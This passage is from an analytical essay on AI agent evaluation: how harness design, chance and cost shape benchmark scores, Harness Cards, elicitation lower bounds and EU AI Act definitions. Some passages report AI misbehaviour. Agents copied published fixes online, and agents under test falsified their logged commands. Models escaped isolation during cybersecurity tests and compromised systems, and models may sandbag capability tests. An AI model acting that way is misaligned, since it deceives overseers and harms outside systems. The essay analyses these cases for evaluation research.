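There were two large exceptions, both involving OpenCode. With Qwen3.8-27B, its success rate on the easier tasks was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses. The probable cause is a small design choice in OpenCode, which, unlike Claude Code, does not prompt the model to continue when its output reaches the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, although that gain could be due to chance.

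With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode did best instead. It solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent, a lead of 14 percentage points. On the easier tasks, the model's scores in the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other. A developer who had tested OpenCode with only one of these models, or on only one of these sets of tasks, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

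### How chance can look like a harness effect

The same DeepSeek model's results show that a single run can be misleading. In its first run on the easier tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that a team with only that run could have published as a harness effect. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

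Liu and Han calculated how large a real difference between harnesses must be before a test is likely to detect it. With 445 tasks, running each harness once detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. With 45 tasks, it detects even a 13-point difference only about half the time. Many published gains from harness changes are smaller than that.

Chance also affects the 7.8 ratio, mainly because its denominator is small. Suppose that two runs of the same agent disagree on a share *f* of *n* tasks. The average of those two runs then has a variance from chance of about *f*/4*n*. If *f* is 8 percent, which is near the top of the range for Liu and Han's reruns of that DeepSeek model on the easier tasks, and *n* is 100, this variance is 2 squared percentage points. That would be enough to produce about half of the 2.37 that Zhang and colleagues found between models.

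Their own reruns suggest much less noise, since no two runs of the same combination differed by more than one point. That is surprisingly steady for 100 tasks. The easier set is four times as large, so its scores should vary less, yet all four of Liu and Han's reruns on it moved the score by 1.2 to 1.8 points. The harness effect doesn't depend on how large the noise is, because GLM-5.1 gained 14 points from the minimal to the full harness in one run and 12 in the other. But the ratio could easily be several times higher or lower than 7.8.

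### Why the studies disagree

Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things. Zhang and colleagues calculated the variance of average scores, while Dan and colleagues divided up the variance of single outcomes, which is far larger. If a share *p* of attempts succeeds, the variance of single outcomes is *p*(1 − *p*). The two results can go on the same scale:

```
Dan and colleagues:      p = 0.939     p(1 − p) = 0.057  =    570 squared points
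   model averages        14.7 / 570    =  2.6%
   harness averages       1.6 / 570    =  0.3%

Zhang and colleagues:    p = 0.581     p(1 − p) = 0.243  =  2,434 squared points
   model averages         0.6 / 2,434  =  0.02%
   harness averages      16.7 / 2,434  =  0.7%
```

The first two percentages nearly match the ones that Dan and colleagues published. On that scale, even the dominant harness effect in the other experiment accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance. A figure such as 0.29 percent mostly reflects how much more the tasks differ from one another than the agents do, so it doesn't mean that a harness can be ignored.

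The two studies disagree whichever scale is used, with model differences larger in one and harness differences larger in the other. A benchmark from another profession helps to explain why. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks for junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The tasks take people five hours on average, and each is graded with partial credit on a rubric of about 150 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.0 in the harness OpenHands, 53.2 in OpenCode and 52.9 in Goose. GPT-5.2 scored 54.5, 56.1 and 56.7 in the same three harnesses, respectively.

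The next table applies the formula behind the 7.8 ratio to the scores from all four studies.

| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Variance across harnesses | Variance across models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 similar models, 3 purpose-built harnesses | 100 coding | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 existing harnesses | 642 coding | 3.7 | 16.8 | 0.2 |
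| The same, without Inkling | 2 similar models, 3 existing harnesses | 642 coding | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Liu and Han | 7 models, 3 existing harnesses | 45 hard coding | 12 | 269 | 0.04 |
| Lau and colleagues | 2 similar models, 3 existing harnesses | 100 banking | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The ratio depends heavily on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That suits their thesis, which covers only models of similar strength, but it also keeps the ratio's denominator small. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness would have lowered the ratio from 7.8 to about 0.24. Leaving out Inkling raises Dan and colleagues' ratio from 0.2 to 0.8, and leaving out the strongest and weakest of Liu and Han's models raises theirs from 0.04 to about 0.35.

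The 7.8 also depends on the range of harnesses. It falls to 3.3 without the minimal harness and to 4.5 without the full one. More important, these harnesses may not resemble the ones that people use. GPT-5.4 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in the full harness, but in Liu and Han's tests on nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved about 68 percent in mini-SWE-agent, which has no self-checks, checkpoints or summaries.

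The two sets of tasks aren't identical, but Zhang and colleagues chose theirs to roughly match the difficulty mix of the whole benchmark, so their set-up probably limited the models' performance. It capped each output at 4,096 tokens and allowed 50 steps, compared with Liu and Han's 300. Under such tight limits, an agent whose harness wastes steps fails tasks it could otherwise have finished.

The banking results are the best check on this explanation, because the two models were about as closely matched as the ones Zhang and colleagues chose and the tasks were long. With existing harnesses, the differences between models were still larger than the differences between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues say that such a result, in an experiment that varies both parts, would count against their thesis. None of the comparisons of existing harnesses in the table supports their claim about what "often"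 happens, although one case doesn't refute it.

Dan and colleagues' scores are also close to the maximum. A model that already solves 97 percent of tasks can gain at most 3 points from a better harness. This limit shrinks the differences between models as well as between harnesses, but it doesn't seem to explain why the model mattered more. On the 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues classify as hard, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of more than 20 percentage points. The gaps between models widened even more, and the ratio fell to 0.13. That ratio is also biased, because a task entered the hard set only if several families of models had failed it.

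### Does recovery from errors belong to the harness?

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their thesis. They say that a better model may make fewer mistakes, but that what happens after a mistake is a property of the harness and doesn't improve with a better model. They define three quantities and attribute them entirely to the harness: whether the agent keeps moving toward its goal, how quickly relevant information leaves the context, and how many steps pass before the model learns of an error.

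The third quantity fits the argument best, since a model can't respond to an error message it never receives. The first quantity fits poorly. In the date-bug run, the harness ran the tests and reported the December failure to the model, which worked out that the year also had to change. A weaker model with the same error message might have edited the wrong line or given up, so the recovery depended on both the model and the harness.

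Mini-SWE-agent is a useful test of the argument because it adds almost nothing to help with recovery. If recovery depended mainly on the harness, mini-SWE-agent should fall well behind Claude Code on long repairs, but it did not in Liu and Han's tests. The theory explains why hiding or delaying errors is harmful, but it gives much less reason to expect large differences between products that all report errors promptly.

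### When the harness makes a large difference

Some published gaps between harnesses are far too large to be chance. Zhang and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests the same models in more than one harness. On a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of tasks in SWE-agent and 34 percent in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, solved 46 percent in SWE-agent and 12 percent in the generalist harness, so Claude led it by 22 points in both. o4-mini scored nearly 48 points lower in the generalist harness. SWE-agent was built for repairing software, so these results compare a specialist harness with a general one.

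*Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova et al., 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out in a command-line terminal. The scores range from 58.0 percent in Claude Code to 79.8 percent in ForgeCode, so harnesses can differ by more than 20 points with one model. This isn't a controlled experiment, however, and most of the entries come from the companies that make the harnesses, which can adjust their products to the benchmark before submitting them. Liu and Han describe a controlled comparison by Vats and Golev, who ran three production harnesses with two models on 50 terminal tasks. With the same model, the harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points.

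Sometimes the gap comes from the adapter, the code that passes the benchmark's task to the agent and collects its work. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a complete one. A low score with the minimal adapter is weak evidence of how the harness would perform in ordinary use.

Web access can distort a comparison too, because the correct repairs for these benchmarks are on public websites. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access downloaded the real repair in 312 of 439 attempts. Attempts that downloaded it passed 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those that never used the network. Claude models looked up the repair in only 4 of 445 of Liu and Han's attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions on 351 tasks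 it appeared to solve, and only 237 of those still passed with GitHub blocked. A harness with a good search tool can therefore beat one without it by finding the answer online. Both teams cut off web access for their main comparisons.

### One model, 62.7 and 99.9 percent

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got very different scores in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 percent in the organization's Standard harness and 99.9 percent in one called the Provider Adapter. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

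The harnesses differed mainly in what they carried from one model call to the next. In the Standard harness, the model could write notes that stayed available throughout a game. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacted the conversation when it grew long. Suppose the model discovered on its fifth move that a red tile opens a door. In the Standard harness, it had to identify this as worth writing down, whereas with the Provider Adapter it could build on its earlier work without a note.

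The two runs also differed in reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 62.7 percent came from the maximum setting and the 99.9 percent from a lower one, "high". The extra effort should have helped the Standard run, so it can't explain that run's lower score. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter. That setting would have left little reasoning to preserve, which suggests that keeping the conversation mattered more than keeping the reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested the two separately.

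OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored three times as high once the harness retained its reasoning and compacted the conversation. OpenAI tested its own model with its own software, but the result fits the later ones.

TNW points out that news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. Those two scores differ in both model and harness. When both models use the Standard harness, they are 55 points apart. If Sol's 7.8 percent had also tripled, it would still have been only about 23 percent, some 77 points below Astra. The headline's claim that the number came from the harness and not the model therefore goes too far. The Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by 37 points, but Sol remained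 far behind with the same kind of help.

This gap is much larger than most of those between coding harnesses, probably because the tasks differ. A coding agent can reread a file whose contents have left its context. In an unfamiliar game, what the agent has learned about the rules may exist only in its own record. If the harness drops part of that record, the model may have no easy way to recover the information.

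### Similar scores at very different costs

Existing harnesses differ more consistently in cost than in success. On the 45 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 1.81 yuan per attempt in Claude Code and 0.56 yuan in OpenCode, or about three times as much in Claude Code. In a second run, it cost about four times as much. Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode solved 36, a difference that Liu and Han couldn't distinguish from chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8 percent more than the cheapest.

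Much of the cost comes from sending the same text again at every step. Let *P* be the fixed text that begins each call, *g* the amount that each step adds to the history, and *n* the number of steps. If the harness never trims anything, the total input is roughly:

```
total  ≈  nP  +  g · n(n − 1)/2
```

The fixed text, mostly instructions and tool descriptions, is about 16,600 tokens long in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. One would expect mini-SWE-agent to be much more economical. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, it took an average of 141 steps on the hard tasks, compared with 104 in Claude Code. Using the typical growth per step that Liu and Han measured:

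```
Claude Code:       104 × 16,600  +  1,308 × 5,356   ≈   8.7 million tokens
mini-SWE-agent:    141 ×    800  +  1,037 × 9,870   ≈  10.3 million tokens
```

This is only a rough estimate, but it reproduces their finding that the harness with the shortest instructions used the most tokens. The extra steps added more text than the short instructions saved. The price difference was small (1.02 yuan per attempt compared with 0.98) because DeepSeek charges very little for recently processed input.

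Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the cost. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, switching from the minimal to the improved harness cut Kimi K2.6's token use from 60.4 to 43.7 million but raised its cost from $24 to $30. The same change lowered GPT-5.4's cost from $34 to $22. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences to pricing and to how each company counts tokens. Prompt caching may also have contributed. The improved harness reorders earlier steps by relevance, so successive contexts rarely begin with the same long text, and the provider charges full price for more of the input.

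Other studies also found that results depended on the pairing of model and harness. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. Lau and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes to do a banking task in OpenCode and 30 in OpenHands, with scores that differed by 1.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 took just under 12 minutes in both.

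Dan and colleagues found that a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a successful one with the same model and harness. The agents kept trying instead of giving up early. A pairing that fails more often therefore tends to cost more per solved task, because fewer of its runs succeed and the failed ones produce more text.

### What the results apply to

For coding work in established harnesses, with generous limits and a working connection to the task, switching to a clearly stronger model affects success far more than switching harnesses. *Agents' Last Exam*, which is not one of the four studies in the table, fits this pattern. Liu and Han report that its twelve models differed by up to 16.8 points in the same harness, while one model's scores differed by up to 4.9 points across five harnesses.

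If a firm has narrowed its choice to a few models with nearly equal scores, the harness deserves about as much attention as the model. The evidence doesn't identify a best harness, because the ranking of harnesses changes from model to model. The firm would have to test its own combinations of model and harness, repeat the runs, and use several hundred tasks to detect a difference of 5 points. Cost is easier to compare, since twofold or threefold differences show up in small tests.

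The harness can matter more than the model when one of the harnesses being compared lacks something the task requires. The minimal harness in Zhang and colleagues' experiment wasted scarce steps, the incomplete adapter didn't connect the agent properly to its task, and the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 kept only the model's notes. Once a harness supplies what was missing, further additions may help much less. For example, removing the file-editing tools from Claude Code changed Claude Opus 5's score on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks by at most one task, presumably because the model could still edit files through the shell.

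*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's performance depends on the pairing of model and harness, not on either alone. The exceptions with OpenCode support that view. But in the two experiments where this can be calculated, specific pairings accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in average scores. A model that performs well in one established harness usually performs well in others.

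Almost all of this evidence comes from programming tasks with automatic tests, which give an agent frequent and fairly reliable feedback. Liu and Han also tried spreadsheet editing and data analysis, with one model, and again found no consistent winner. None of the experiments cited here covers work that lasts for days, or tasks where mistakes stay hidden until much later. A harness that keeps good records and checks results might matter more there, because the task itself would give the model less feedback.

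## What should an evaluation say about the system it tested?

Suppose a leaderboard for coding agents has these two invented rows:

| Rank | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aster 2 | 71% |
| 2 | Birch 4 | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that people can read Aster's score in three ways. A researcher comparing models treats it as a measure of Aster. Someone following the field compares it with last year's best score to measure progress on the benchmark. A firm choosing a product treats it as a measure of the agent. Zhang and colleagues think that only the last reading is well defined, because a model and a harness produced the score together. The firm still needs to know which harness the test used.

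Now suppose that Aster's developers used a harness with generous limits, while Birch's used a minimal one. If someone ran both models in both harnesses, the results might be:

| | Generous harness | Minimal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Aster 2 | 71% | 62% |
| Birch 4 | 74% | 66% |

Birch does better in each harness, so the leaderboard ranked the models in the wrong order, even though both of its scores were accurate.

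Changing the harness can change a model's score by more than the gap between leading models. On one SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in a standard harness. The six leading models were 4.9 points apart in the standard harness.

### One harness for every model, or a grid

The simplest remedy is to run every model in the same harness. Evaluators often use a minimal harness, such as mini-SWE-agent. In the invented example, they would publish one column of the second table, and Birch would lead.

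The result then holds only for that harness, which may suit some models better than others. *ShellBench* (2026) ran 11 models in five harnesses on everyday tasks and measured how far each model's score in each harness was from that model's average. The typical difference (one standard deviation) was 1.4 points in OpenClaw and 4.7 in Claude Code. Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1 percent in Claude Code, 9.2 points below its average, so a benchmark that used only Claude Code would have underrated it.

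A harness from a neutral organization can also favor some models. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, to harnesses associated with each model's family. The Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher in their own family's harness, and the GLM model scored higher in Inspect. The pattern was the same in all three repetitions.

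A fixed harness is useful as a common baseline, though it can't show how much the harness itself matters. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) suggests organizing conference tracks or journal issues around one specified release of a harness, so that research teams can compare their changes with the same starting point.

A grid can, because it varies both the model and the harness. Zhang and colleagues' minimum is two models in two harnesses, with the tasks, model settings and stopping rules held constant. The invented grid shows how much each model gains from the generous harness, and the difference between those gains is the interaction:

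```
(71 − 62) − (74 − 66)  =  1 point
```

If the interaction is small, the gap between the two models is about the same in either harness. Zhang and colleagues also recommend a statistic called partial eta squared:

```
η²  =  SS(interaction) / [ SS(interaction) + SS(error) ]
```

SS is a sum of squares, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They warn that the statistic tends to be too high in small grids. It also doesn't show whether any models changed rank, so they want evaluators to count those reversals separately.

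Testing a grid of models and harnesses multiplies the cost. Zhang and colleagues' experiment needed 1,800 attempts, which cost only $216, or about 12 cents each, but would have taken 84 hours if run one after another. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on their Claude Code runs. At that price, testing three models in each of three harnesses, with two runs per task on all 642 of their tasks, would cost about $33,500.

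### Reruns beside every claimed difference

Neither design shows whether a difference is due to chance. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. They also cite a vendor that advertises a smaller advantage, 2.4 points, over Claude Code with the same model. They therefore want evaluators to report a rerun alongside every difference between harnesses.

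One rerun may be far too few when agents are similar. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), agents tuned code that made predictions from flight data. Six pairings of agent and model had average scores with a spread of 0.0095 on an accuracy measure called AUC, while runs of the same pairing typically varied by 0.0107. Comparisons using three runs per pairing favored the weaker pairing 28 to 44 percent of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Few teams would pay for that many runs, but they can still report that the agents were too close to rank.

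### The Harness Card

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. The scores came from different harnesses. One was the benchmark's official agent loop, but its version label had since moved, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi couldn't easily tell which version had run.

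They then audited 12 well-known benchmark papers. They gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for its information on each of five topics: the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older benchmarks that test models directly. None of the eight reported the cost of its runs. One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, and some of the scores were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness, although it sent prompts straight to the models and so had little harness to describe.

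Zhang and colleagues propose a standard form with seven layers, called the Harness Card. The next table is a shortened version of their list of required information, filled in for the date-bug agent.

| Layer | What evaluators should disclose | The date-bug agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its file and network access, its limits on time and steps | At most 20 model calls; network access and time limit not specified |
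| Tool | The tools, the format of errors, which failures the harness retries | A shell and a file editor; raw output and errors; retries not specified |
| Context | Size limit, trimming, summaries, lasting memory | About 16,000 tokens; over that, a note replaces the oldest tool output longer than 5,000 tokens; no summaries or lasting memory |
| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule, delegation, rollback | One loop, which stops at an output with no tool request; no sub-agents |
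| Observability | Logs that people can check afterwards | Messages, commands and results; whether the removed test logs survive is not specified |
| Verification | Checks on outputs, edits and finished work | The line to be replaced must occur exactly once; no check of the final answer |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | A list of permitted commands; no human approval |

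The missing entries would matter for a benchmark score. Network access may be the most important, since agents with web access often download published fixes. Zhang and colleagues list it as required information, but their own sample card leaves it out.

The card describes only the harness, so a reader also needs to know about the model. Dan and colleagues report results per system, which they define as a model, a scaffold and an effort setting together. Kimi K3 at maximum effort in mini-SWE-agent solved 97.5 percent of their tasks, and GPT-6 Astra at high effort in Codex solved 96.9 percent. These labels tell a reader that the two systems differ in all three parts. They also discourage a ranking of the models, and rightly so, because Kimi K3's score in Pi was below Astra's. (All of these differences are within the margins of error.)

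An evaluation should report how the harness was configured as well as its name. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness, both with a context window of about 20,000 tokens. One sent the model the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the first configuration and 72 in the second.

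Harnesses also change quickly. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular ones have more than two releases a day, so a card needs to give the exact version. Gertler and colleagues would go further and record five things: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, important changes during the run, and the configuration and outcome at the end. If the date-bug agent could edit its own settings and added a command to its permitted list halfway through a run, a card written on the release date would not include that change.

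The agent shouldn't be able to alter this record. Gertler and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under test shared ways to make the logged commands differ from the ones that ran. METR investigated the incident and found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Gertler and colleagues suggest that a company worried that a detailed record would reveal trade secrets can leave source code and private prompts out of the public version. The company could publish a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and let authorized auditors compare it with the original. Gertler and colleagues expect leaderboards to put pressure on companies by requiring disclosure for entry, and large customers to do so by requiring it before they buy. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to also require one extra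 test in which something other than the model changes.

### How many decisions does the harness take from the model?

Describing the tested system in full doesn't make a benchmark valid if the harness does the work that the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found this problem in ComtradeBench, where an agent must collect trade records from a simulated online service that delivers them in pages, sometimes fails, and mixes in duplicates and rows of totals. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

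The researchers then varied how much the harness did, using three levels:

- **L0:** The harness retries failed requests, fetches every page, removes duplicates and totals, and submits the result. The model only fills in a template.
- **L1:** The harness fetches the pages and writes the final file, but the model decides whether to retry or skip a failed request.
- **L2:** The model makes all of these decisions, then writes out the cleaned records and submits them.

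They also replaced the scorer. The original one checked the format of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, so a set of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set. The new scorer compares the submission with the true records:

```
precision  =  correct records submitted / all records submitted
recall     =  correct records submitted / all true records
F1         =  2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
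```

They tried every combination of L0 or L2 with the old or new scorer, using seven models on a task with duplicate records. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | L0, old scorer | L0, new scorer | L2, old scorer | L2, new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
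| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

At L0, all seven models submitted identical files, so a better scorer couldn't separate them. At L2, the old scorer gave Llama more than half marks for records that were all wrong. The models' real differences appeared only when both the harness and the scorer changed. L1 revealed almost nothing, because no model chose to skip a request in any of 120 attempts.

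L2 doesn't completely isolate the model's judgment, because the model also has to copy every record into its submission, and the weakest models failed at that. At L1, Llama collected about 83 percent of the records. The researchers excluded one task because its 750 rows were too many for a single submission. L2 is also an odd way to build a product, since a few lines of ordinary code can remove duplicates reliably. The full comparison comes from one benchmark that its own developers repaired, so other benchmarks may change less.

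The right level depends on what the evaluators want to claim. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues sensibly propose that the harness must leave to the model every decision that the benchmark is meant to measure. If it doesn't, evaluators should either return those decisions to the model or present the score as the performance of the whole system. In the date-bug run, a score could reflect the model's choices about when to run the tests and when to stop, but it couldn't show whether the model would have kept the right logs, because the harness chose which ones to remove.

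### Why a weak harness gives only a lower bound

In safety testing, a weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose evaluators measure whether a model can carry out some dangerous task. Let S(M, H) be the success rate of model M in harness H. Apart from chance, their result can't exceed the success rate in the best possible harness:

```
S(M, H_test)  ≤  max over H of S(M, H)
```

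Nobody knows the highest score a model could get, because nobody can try every harness. A high score shows that the model has the capability, but a low score may only show that the evaluators didn't bring it out. If Lewis's 169 tasks had been dangerous and a company had set its limit at 60 successes, the same model would have been under the limit in one configuration and over it in the other.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's result is limited by the developer's own prompts, scaffold and budget for further training. An outsider with a better harness or more computing power may get more from the same model, and a model may also deliberately underperform on a test. The paper recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, together with the conditions of elicitation.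 Developers who release a model's weights should do elicitation testing before release, because they lose control of the model afterwards. Those who run the model on their own servers can keep monitoring what customers get it to do.

Evaluators have known about the problem for years. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR showed in 2024 that better elicitation changed results on certain agent tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, observed the same year that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. Both findings concern older models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

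It is harder to say how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's justification at 50 percent. The developer's policy lists prompt engineering, further training and tools as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities", but doesn't show that this effort would match an attacker's. A test can't prove that no better harness exists, but evaluators can report which harness they used, how many attempts they allowed and whether the last improvements still raised the score. If those improvements produced large gains, the true capability is probably well above the published number.

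### The system tested and the system sold

Safety evaluators sometimes test a model without the protections it will have when customers use it. OpenAI did so in its cybersecurity tests of July 2026, when its models escaped their isolation and compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure and other organizations' systems. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI later built an evaluation to measure how readily its models attack systems outside the permitted scope. In preliminary experiments, replacing the research set-up with a production harness and system prompt could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold. The figure comes from one evaluation by the company that sells the product, so it doesn't show that production harnesses reduce other risks as much.

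Evaluators have good reason to switch safeguards off when testing capability, because someone may find a way around them and a refusal is weak evidence of what the model could have done. But OpenAI's later evaluation measured a propensity, meaning how readily an agent does something in given circumstances. The lower-bound argument doesn't apply to propensities, because a more capable harness can make unwanted behavior either more or less frequent. A customer who saw only the research result might greatly overestimate the risk from the product. A government couldn't learn from the product result how the model would behave if someone stole its weights and ran it in another harness. Evaluators therefore need to state which safeguards were active and whether they measured a capability or a propensity.

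The same mismatch occurs in ordinary benchmarks. Dan and colleagues made their test fairer by banning web access, but customers of Claude Code and Codex normally have web tools, so the scores are for a restricted version of each product.

### Is the deployed agent the only thing worth testing?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison of models has to isolate what the model contributes. They accept that customers use a model only inside a harness, which may lead some people to consider separating the two artificial.

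The objection is mostly right for the billing firm. The firm should test the date-bug agent on its own software, with the settings it intends to use, and has little reason to care which part of the agent is responsible for the result. But it does need to care if it considers replacing the model, because it can't infer from the agent's overall score how another model would perform in the same harness.

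The objection is weakest for dangerous capabilities. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before other people have built most of the agents that will use it. As *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes, testing the model is the only tool a developer has at that stage. Testing "the deployed agent" once isn't enough, because customers choose different settings and the harness keeps changing. The developer needs to test the model's capabilities with the strongest harness it can build and the safeguards off. It also needs to test the product as customers receive it, and repeat that test when the product changes substantially.

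## What do laws and standards call these systems, and what follows from the words?

A company that wants to sell the date-bug agent in Europe has to know whether it is supplying an AI model, an AI system or both, because the European Union's AI Act sets different duties for each. The Act doesn't define "harness", "scaffold" or "agent", so the company has to work out where those fit.

### Model and system in the EU AI Act

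Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The European Commission also uses a rough test, under which a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or audio, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

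Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments.

According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, models are not AI systems on their own. To become AI systems, they "require the addition of further components, such as for example a user interface".

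That is easy to satisfy, since a text box seems to be enough. A plain chatbot and the date-bug agent are both AI systems, even though one answers questions and the other runs commands, a difference that matters a lot in the engineering definitions of "agent".

A harness is part of the system rather than the model. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list computer code, instructions, programs and applications among a system's software components, which covers the loop, the tools and the rule for removing old logs. The status of a harness sold without a model is less clear. An ordinary loop infers nothing, so it probably doesn't meet the definition until someone connects a model. A harness that comes with its own small model for summarizing the record might already meet it.

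The rules for models still apply after someone builds a model into a system. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a company that sells a system containing its own model is generally placing that model on the market too. A company that sells its own model inside its own harness, as OpenAI does with Codex, therefore has duties for both the model and the system.

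### What the Commission has written about agents

The European Commission has issued guidance that mentions agents, but no separate guidelines on them. Its fullest general statement is a short FAQ answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which was online by May 2026, when the law firm ECIJA reported it in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Commission writes that "AI agent" is "not legally defined" and that agents are not a separate category. In its view, the existing definitions cover agents because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, since it usually has an interface. The Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary".

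In July, the European Commission issued a more demanding text, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). It interprets Article 50, under which people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. An agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will deal with people must design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Mayer Brown's lawyers comment that this may go further than companies had expected.

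Under the same guidelines, the rule covers coding agents but not code completion. The Commission excludes code completion because nobody converses with it. Macedo also excludes it, but because it doesn't run a task. The Commission also excludes calls between machines whose outputs aren't meant to reach a person. A sub-agent that searches files and reports only to the main agent would therefore seem to need no disclosure, although the agent that talks to the user would.

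Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several linked agents would count as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise a company could split a hiring tool into five agents, none of which makes a hiring decision, and claim that none is high-risk. The rule sensibly defines a system by its purpose instead of its code, but it doesn't settle the earlier question of whether a group of agents is one system or many in other contexts.

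None of this guidance is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. More guidance may follow. The Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its future work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Definitions elsewhere

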